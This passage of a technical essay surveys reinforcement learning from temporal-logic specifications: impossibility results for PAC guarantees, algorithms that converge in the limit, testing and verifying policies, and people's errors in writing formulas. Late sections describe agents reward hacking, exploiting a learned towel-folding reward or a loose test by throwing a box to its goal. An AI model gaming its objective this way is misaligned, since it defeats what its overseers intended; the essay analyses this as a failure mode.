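The algorithm could also choose between policies at random. Its chances of choosing a good enough policy in the two environments still add up to at most 1, so in one of them the chance is at most 0.5. Its probability of failure there is at least 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.495, which is more than the 0.1 the user allowed.

More samples solve the problem for this value of p, but not for smaller ones. If δ is the acceptable probability of failure, Yang and colleagues show that the algorithm needs at least

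N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁸, that is about 161 million. For p = 10⁻¹⁰ it is about 16 billion. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed N is enough for every environment.

The same pair rules out a guarantee for "always avoid q", because every run eventually ends in either h or q. The 2025 tutorial sketches the proof with a slightly different pair, but its reasoning covers only policies that commit to one action. Alur and colleagues give the full proof for a safety formula, which also covers policies that use randomness and memory.

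Here, "intractable" refers only to the number of samples needed, although it usually refers to computing time. Yang and colleagues' proof applies even to algorithms that have unlimited computation and can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state. If the transition probabilities were known, standard methods could compute an optimal policy.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms in this kind of environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to learn a good policy rose steeply as p fell, consistent with the theorem.

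### Small errors in the model

Both negative results arise because open-ended specifications are not robust. A specification is robust if a policy that is optimal in a slightly inaccurate model of the environment is still nearly optimal in the real one. Here, the two environments differ by 10⁻⁸ in a few probabilities, but mistaking one for the other reduces the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

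Discounted rewards are robust, but they can give almost no weight to a distant goal. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching h is worth only about a millionth at the start, because the agent will probably take so long to get there. Every policy is therefore within 0.1 of optimal, including one that always takes the wrong action. The PAC guarantee for discounted rewards is valid, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will ever reach h.

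This matters more the longer the agent operates. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 10⁸ steps in about four months, so over several years it would probably meet an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per step. But the theorem concerns the worst case. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

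### Where guarantees are possible

A specification is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach h within 100 steps" is finitary. "Eventually h" and "always avoid q" are not, because a run that hasn't reached h or q after a million steps may still reach it later.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has a PAC learning algorithm if and only if it is finitary. This result is stronger than the theorem by Alur and colleagues, which shows only that no algorithm can give the guarantee for safety formulas as a class. Yang and colleagues show that for every non-finitary formula, some loop of events can repeat any number of times and still leave open whether the formula will be satisfied. They then label the states of their two environments so that the agent repeats this loop while it is in g, and satisfies the formula exactly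 when it reaches h. For "always keep clear of the shelves", g and h are states where the agent is clear of the shelves, and q is a state where it has hit one.

SpectRL tasks with a fixed deadline are finitary, so the guarantee is possible for them, but it can require many samples. Yang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of between 8 and 16 when the deadline doubles, and it also grows with the size of the formula's automaton.

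A deadline changes the task, much as discounting does. With p = 10⁻⁸ and a deadline of 1,000 steps, even the best policy reaches h with a probability of about 0.00001, so every policy is again within the tolerance. A deadline is reasonable if the task really has one, as when a delivery has to arrive by noon, but less so if someone added it only to obtain a guarantee.

### Rewards have the same problem

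Alur and colleagues prove that rewards can express reachability and safety if the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted total. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step after the agent first reaches s1. A run that takes a thousand steps to get there still has a long-run average of 1, so in the four-state example a1 scores 0.5 and a2 scores 1, exactly their satisfaction probabilities. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that formulas are harder to learn from than rewards.

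They also show that, for the formula "visit b infinitely often", no single reward machine that sees only the labels works in every environment, because a run can satisfy the formula while visiting b as rarely as we like. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, nevertheless found a translation to average rewards that preserves optimal policies for all of LTL. The translation applies to the environment combined with an automaton for the formula.

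But average rewards have no PAC guarantee either. If they had one, it would carry over to safety formulas, which cannot have one. So the difficulty comes from the open-ended goal, whether a person writes it as a formula or as rewards. A discounted reward avoids the difficulty by changing the problem so that the distant future hardly counts.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), a later paper by Yang, Littman and Carbin, generalizes the dividing line. Roughly, an objective is continuous if a long enough initial part of any run determines its score to within any error we choose. Discounted rewards have this property, but "eventually h" does not.

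This still weakens Bansal's case in one respect, because formulas are clearly more expressive than discounted reward machines only for open-ended tasks, and no algorithm can provide a PAC guarantee for those tasks.

### Guarantees that need extra knowledge

A PAC guarantee becomes possible again if the user can rule out the environments that prevent it, for example by knowing a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, and an action has been tried about 4,600 times in a state without leaving it, the user can be 99% confident that the action never leads out of that state. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published an algorithm that uses such a bound in 2019. It can also run for a fixed time and report the tolerance it has achieved, though Yang and colleagues point out that this may be 1, in which case there is no guarantee.

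Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (2024), instead assume that the user knows the expected conditional distance. This is the average number of steps to the target, counting only the runs that get there. If that average is at most L, few successful runs can take many times longer than L, so a long enough deadline does little harm. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), extend this idea to games between two players. Asadi and colleagues set the deadline at

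H = 2(L + 1) / tolerance

and prove that it costs at most half the tolerance. An algorithm for tasks with deadlines can then use the other half. In the four-state example with ε = 0.001, a2 takes about 1,001 steps on average, so a tolerance of 0.1 gives a deadline of 20,040 steps. By then the agent has almost certainly reached s1.

Knowing which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, can also be enough. In Yang and colleagues' pair, a learner with this knowledge would immediately know which action leads to h. The tutorial lists one more such assumption, a known mixing time, which is roughly how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

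The person who wrote the simulator could supply each of these facts. In a real warehouse, somebody would have to estimate them, and the guarantee would depend on how accurate those estimates were.

Another approach is to change the logic. In discounted LTL, which Alur and five others studied in 2023, later events count for less, and formulas translate directly into discounted rewards. Geometric LTL, an earlier proposal by Littman and others, gives each "eventually" or "always" a random time limit. If the limit has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, the gamble on a1 scores about 0.5 and a2 about 0.09. The formula is easier to learn, but the gamble still scores higher, as it does with the discounted reward.

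### Guarantees only in the limit

Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee that doesn't require such knowledge. It means that an algorithm's policies approach the best possible satisfaction probability as training continues indefinitely. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed whether such an algorithm exists for LTL as an open problem. Le and colleagues solved it by using their translation to average rewards and then training with a series of discount factors that approach 1. In the four-state example with ε = 0.001, discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 favour the gamble, the last only slightly, while 0.9999 and above favour a2. The method therefore eventually settles on a2, but someone who doesn't know ε can't tell when it has.

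*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, including Bansal, 2026) works directly with the transition probabilities. At stage k, its algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and uses the same number as its tolerance and its acceptable probability of failure. This assumption may be wrong in early stages. But if the smallest probability is 10⁻⁸, it is correct from stage 27 onwards, and each of those stages has a valid PAC guarantee.

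Two more steps give exact optimality. An environment with finitely many states has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, so there is a gap between the best and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal. The failure probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm fails at only finitely many stages and, after some stage, produces only optimal policies.

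The user cannot tell when this stage has arrived. The gap can be extremely small. For four states, two actions and coin-flip probabilities, its proven lower bound is about one in a trillion. Results on nine standard benchmarks were much better than this worst case, and the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. But in one benchmark, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability did not begin to close until around stage 16, so it had a good policy long before it could show that the policy was good.

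The algorithm also has to store an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. Chang and Bansal (2026) avoid this in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* with an algorithm called Quasar, which stores only the estimated chance of reaching the target for each pair of state and action. The target has a fixed value of 1, and dead ends have a value of 0. After each step, Quasar moves the estimate towards the best estimate in the next state. This is Q-learning, a standard algorithm for rewards, without the discount factor.

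Removing the discount factor breaks the usual proof, which relies on discounting to shrink errors at every update. Chang and Bansal instead use the expected time until a run ends. If that time is at most T from any state, under any policy, then each update multiplies a suitably weighted measure of the error by at most 1 − 1/T on average. This requires that every run eventually reach either the target or a dead end. Chang and Bansal describe a guarantee in the limit as "close to the best one can hope for" with specifications.

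In tests on the same nine benchmarks, a version of Quasar that replays each run backwards estimated the satisfaction probability to within 0.01 every time. The staged algorithm did so on only two, where it needed 28 million and 930 million samples and Quasar needed 5 and 7. These figures overstate Quasar's advantage. On six benchmarks the correct answer is 1, and replaying a single successful run backwards is enough to set the estimate at the starting state to 1. On a seventh the answer is almost 0, which is Quasar's initial estimate. The other two are better tests, and Quasar needed about 10,000 and 10 million samples on them. The comparison also doesn't measure the quality of the policy, which the staged algorithm gets right early, long before it estimates the probability accurately.

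Three of the nine benchmarks contained regions where the agent could wander forever, so Chang and Bansal first merged each region into a single state. Any environment can be simplified this way, but this requires knowing which transitions are possible. In an unknown environment, the agent would have to discover these regions from samples and could easily miss a rare transition out of one.

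## Checking the result, and getting the specification right

After training, someone must decide whether the policy is good enough to use. Bansal claimed in 2022 that logical specifications "facilitate testing and verification" of the learned policy, but gave this only one sentence. A formula makes it easy to test the policy by running it and checking what happens. Verification requires proving that the policy satisfies the formula, which remains hard.

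### Testing a policy

A program can check whether a finite run satisfies a formula. Suppose the formula is the nine-room one, "((eventually S1 or eventually S2) ; eventually S3) ensuring avoid O", and a recorded run visits S2 at step 12 and S3 at step 35. The program looks for a way to split the run so that the visit to S2 is in the first part and the visit to S3 is in the second. Any split between those steps works. It then checks that no state in the run lies in O. The program needs a test for whether a state is in each region, but it needs no information about how the policy works.

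A finite recording can't always show whether an open-ended formula is true. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to real-valued measurements and allows a time limit on each operator. If all the limits are finite, a finite recording is enough, and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how to compute the required length from the formula. For example, "Reach the shelf within 10 seconds, then the bay within another 20" requires a 30-second recording.

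Checking many runs gives an estimate of the satisfaction probability. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the share of successes in n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

To get an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, we set t = 0.05 and make the right-hand side at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. An error below 0.01 takes 25 times as many runs, or about 18,400.

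These numbers don't depend on the transition probabilities or the size of the environment or neural network. This is consistent with the impossibility results for PAC guarantees, because measuring one policy on a task with a deadline is much easier than finding a near-optimal policy for a task without one.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. If all 738 runs succeed, the tester can be 95% confident only that the policy fails less than about 0.4% of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. A test in a simulator also measures only how the policy performs in the simulator.

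Similar methods can cover a family of tasks. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a lower bound on a policy's performance in each of several sampled tasks and combines these bounds into one for unseen tasks from the same distribution.

Hand-written rewards are less useful for testing, because different behaviour can produce the same total. Under the slide code's rules, a total of 5 could mean five laps that avoid O, or fifteen laps and one step through O. But a reward machine that gives reward only for success would pass and fail the same runs as a formula, as would any program that correctly recognises success. So the advantage comes from defining success explicitly, and a formula is only one way to do that.

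### Proving that a neural network satisfies a formula

In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a run that violates the formula. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none. Model checking, a standard verification method, explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that the formula holds or produces a counterexample.

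A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so a program can't check a finite list of all its possible executions. One alternative is to compute with sets of states. The program starts with every state in which the robot might begin, then repeatedly computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later. If none of these sets touches a shelf, the robot is safe. But the exact sets quickly become too complicated to handle, so the program replaces them with simpler, larger ones. If this widens the set by 10% at every step, the set is about 117 times too wide after 50 steps. It will then probably overlap a shelf even if the robot never goes near one.

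Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma point out that for general environments with continuous states, it is undecidable whether a given policy satisfies even a simple "reach this region" specification, so no method can decide every case. A proof also needs a model of the environment, but reinforcement learning assumes that the transition probabilities are unknown.

In their 2025 tutorial, Bansal and three co-authors call verifying learned policies "orthogonal" to learning from specifications. They list several approaches, including replacing the network with a simpler program and adding a safeguard that blocks violations while the policy runs. This position is more modest than the 2022 claim. A verification tool needs a precise property to prove, and a formula supplies one, but most of the verification work remains after the formula is written.

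Some methods combine learning with proof. Ambadkar and co-authors cite CLAPS, a 2023 method by Žikelić and others that learns neural-network policies with formal guarantees for SpectRL formulas. Long et al. (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, prove that policies on standard control benchmarks are stable, which means roughly that the system settles at a target state and stays there. Temporal formulas can express a wider range of properties than stability.

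### Certificates for unseen tasks

Bansal's own work on certification has a different aim. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Certification-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal compare how well different algorithms handle unseen tasks from a family. Their 2026 paper, *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, adds obstacles. In one of its task families, a car has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, and both the start and goal shift by one unit from each task to the next.

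A certificate here is a function that assigns a number to each state in each task. In the 2026 version, it has to meet four conditions:

- The number is never negative in the safe states of the demonstration runs.
- Along each demonstration, it falls by more than some fixed amount at every step until the goal.
- It falls from one task to the next.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.

Suppose the number starts at 10 and falls by more than 0.5 at each step. It can't go below 0 before the run reaches the goal, so the run must get there within 20 steps. The run also can't have passed through an unsafe state, because the number would have been negative there. Subramanian and colleagues therefore prove that if a certificate exists, all the demonstrations solve their tasks. The 2025 paper also claims the converse, but the 2026 version drops that claim. However, a program could have checked the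 demonstrations directly, and the theorem doesn't cover the policies being evaluated.

In practice, a neural network learns the certificate from demonstrations of the first four or five tasks. Training penalises it for breaking the conditions but doesn't prove that it meets them. The researchers then run each algorithm on 6 or 15 unseen tasks and count how often its runs break the conditions.

In the 2025 experiments, one algorithm had a violation rate of 4.83% and passed all 15 unseen tasks, while another had a rate of 92.93% and passed none. However, Subramanian and colleagues define "passed" as having a low enough violation rate, so the two measures were bound to agree. The 2026 version compares violations with the number of tasks actually solved, and again finds that algorithms with fewer violations solve more tasks. Part of this agreement is still automatic on tasks with obstacles, because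 every step after a collision counts as a violation.

The method could also penalise a policy that takes a good route unlike the demonstrated ones, because the violation rate partly measures resemblance to the demonstrations. In the 2025 experiments, an algorithm's runs typically broke fewer conditions when the certificate came from that algorithm's own runs than when it came from a planner's.

The main benefit of a certificate is that it can show the step where progress stopped, whereas a failed run shows only that something went wrong. But it requires good demonstrations, and Subramanian and colleagues consider only deterministic environments, in which an action always has the same result in the same state. Anyone who only wants to know how often a policy succeeds can check its runs against the formula.

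### Whether the formula means what its author meant

All of this checks the policy against the formula. If the formula is wrong, a policy can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

The 2025 tutorial shows how easily this could happen. It writes the warehouse task in LTL as "Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o" and a similar task in SpectRL as "Eventually B Ensuring ¬O". A footnote relates "ensuring" to the "always" of temporal logic. But a run satisfies a SpectRL formula if an initial stretch of it does, so a robot that delivers its box and then drives into a shelf satisfies the SpectRL formula and violates the LTL one. The nine-room formula likewise forbids O only until the task is complete. Either meaning could be the right one, but a user who confuses them may get a robot that avoids shelves only until it has delivered the box.

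*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies such mistakes. The work began after two of the team attended a talk on using LTL for robots, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed an error in the speaker's introduction to LTL. Over two years, the team surveyed three classes of students in a logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula.

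They made errors in all three, but most often when translating English into LTL, which is what someone who specifies a task has to do. One practice sentence was "x1 holds after one or more steps", which in LTL is "next (eventually x1)". Without "next", the formula is already true if x1 holds at the start.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can tell what a formula allows. They showed 62 people positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. Participants had to say whether the specification was valid (every plan that met it would win), whether some plans that met it would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

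Participants did much better on valid specifications than on those that allowed a loss, which they usually got wrong. This bias is dangerous in a reviewer, who must notice what a formula fails to forbid. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were especially prone to overconfidence.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers, published between 2012 and 2022, that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's authors.

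These results count against the tutorial's claim that formulas are "more intuitive", but they don't refute it. The specifications in the experiment had between 17 and 49 symbols, many more than "Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o", and participants also had to reason about the game. Most importantly, neither study compared formulas with reward functions, which people may understand even less well. The claim that formulas are more precise is better supported, since a formula has an exact meaning even if its author misunderstands it.

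Programs can catch some of these mistakes before training, such as contradictory requirements, though consistent requirements can still describe the wrong task. For example, "reach the bay within 10 seconds" and "stay at the charger for the first 20 seconds" can't both hold if the bay and the charger are in different places. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for detecting such contradictions, but describes checking large sets of requirements efficiently as an open problem.

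### Refining a coarse formula

A formula can also be correct but too coarse to help an agent learn. AutoSpec, the tool by Ambadkar and co-authors, works with DiRL and similar algorithms. When the policy for an edge of the abstract graph succeeds too rarely, the tool examines its runs and tries four changes in order:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that runs have actually reached, and adds places where runs failed to the region to avoid.
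2. It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It separates starting states that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps only the good ones.
4. It looks for a detour through other regions in the graph.

In one test, the target region contained a trap from which the agent couldn't escape. Removing the trap from that region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. Adding a waypoint to a long route raised the success rate from 20% to 90%. On randomly generated maps with a hundred rooms, DiRL succeeded about 20% of the time alone and about 60% with AutoSpec, while the average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds.

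AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and co-authors combined it with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its practice over all the edges at once, some edges had no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not refine them.

Ambadkar and co-authors prove that every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec can't make the task easier by loosening the formula. For the same reason, it can't repair a formula that names the wrong destination or forbids something harmless. It is also unlikely to detect a missing safety condition. If whoever writes the formula forgets to mention O and the agent learns to drive straight through it, the success rate will be high and won't trigger a refinement. AutoSpec can make a formula easier to learn from, but someone still has to check that the formula describes the right task.

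### Formulas and learned rewards

For tasks that nobody can define exactly, a common alternative is a reward learned from human demonstrations or preferences. In the preference-based method that Christiano and others introduced in 2017, people compare short clips of the agent's behaviour. An algorithm fits a reward function that gives higher totals to the clips they prefer, and the agent trains on that function. Neither Bansal's 2022 survey nor the 2025 tutorial compares formulas with learned rewards, although both approaches address the same difficulty with hand-written rewards.

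| | Logical specification | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| What people provide | a formula, and a test for each elementary condition | demonstrations, or comparisons between runs |
| Where it fits best | tasks whose success a program can test | tasks that people can judge but not define |
| How it goes wrong | the formula or a test allows something unintended | the reward is wrong for behaviour unlike the examples |
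| What people can inspect | the formula, and why a run passed or failed | the examples and the scores, but rarely the reasons for a score |

A formula suits a task like "Bring the box to the bay without touching a shelf", while a learned reward suits "Fold the towel neatly", because most people recognise a neatly folded towel but couldn't write a test for one that covers every arrangement of cloth. Many real tasks, such as folding a towel neatly while keeping clear of people's hands, have both kinds of requirement.

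Manganaris and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can produce unsafe behaviour through reward hacking, and imitation learning through overfitting to demonstrations. Learned rewards are vulnerable to hacking because people compare only a small sample of possible behaviours, while training searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose that in every clip people saw, a towel that looked small from above was also neatly folded. A towel crumpled into a ball also looks small from above, so the learned reward might score it just as highly. New comparisons can correct this, but only after the agent has learned to exploit the error and a person has noticed.

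Agents can exploit formulas too. If the test for "the box is at the bay" only checks the box's position, a robot that throws the box there passes. Manganaris and colleagues suggest that formal specifications reduce such exploitation. This is plausible because whoever writes a formula can check it for loopholes before training, but the capture-the-flag results suggest that people are bad at finding them. Loopholes in the tests may be even harder to find, especially if a test is itself a neural network that recognises boxes in camera images.

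### Combining formulas with learning

Some methods fit a reward to rankings that come from an automaton instead of from people. In Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, the automaton counts how many subgoals a run completed in the right order, and the algorithm scores the run by

(large weight × subgoals completed) − (small weight × distance to the next subgoal)

With weights of 100 and 1, a run that completes two subgoals and ends five cells from the third scores 195. A run that completes one subgoal and ends one cell from the second scores 99. The algorithm uses the scores only to rank the runs, then fits a reward function that gives higher-ranked runs a higher total reward.

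Alinejad and colleagues report that this method often outperformed reward machines in tests on small grids, a simplified mountain-driving task and a simulated warehouse robot. They also prove that the final policy is nearly optimal, assuming that the learned totals are already close to the true ones for most runs. Rankings alone can't ensure this closeness, because doubling every reward changes the totals but not the ranking.

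With this method, nobody has to choose exact reward values, but someone still has to choose the weights and the distance measure. The method can't capture preferences that are missing from the automaton, so it is more an alternative to reward shaping than a way to learn what people want.

Learning the specification comes closer to that. Shah (2026), in *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, describes an algorithm that builds an automaton from answers to questions about whether an example is acceptable and which of two examples is better. It needs more questions when some answers are wrong. Unlike a learned reward, the automaton is an explicit set of rules, so a program can check runs against it.

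Explicit rules aren't always readable, however. Siu and colleagues quote a formula that was learned from data in earlier work. One of its conditions requires a height to stay below 1.69 between times 470 and 491. A reader can see how to test this condition but not why anyone would want it.

Language models can also translate ordinary English into temporal logic. In July 2025, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warned that the models make mistakes and need accurate human supervision. Models have improved greatly since, but even a better model can't resolve an ambiguity without knowing what the user wants. For example, "Deliver the box and avoid the shelves" leaves open whether the robot may hit a shelf after the delivery. The supervisor also has to read the formula, and the study by Siu and colleagues suggests that people tend to approve formulas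 they should reject.

A translator could instead show the user two short runs that its candidate formulas treat differently, such as one where the robot stops after the delivery and one where it then hits a shelf. The user would say which runs are acceptable, much as in Shah's method, without having to read any logic.
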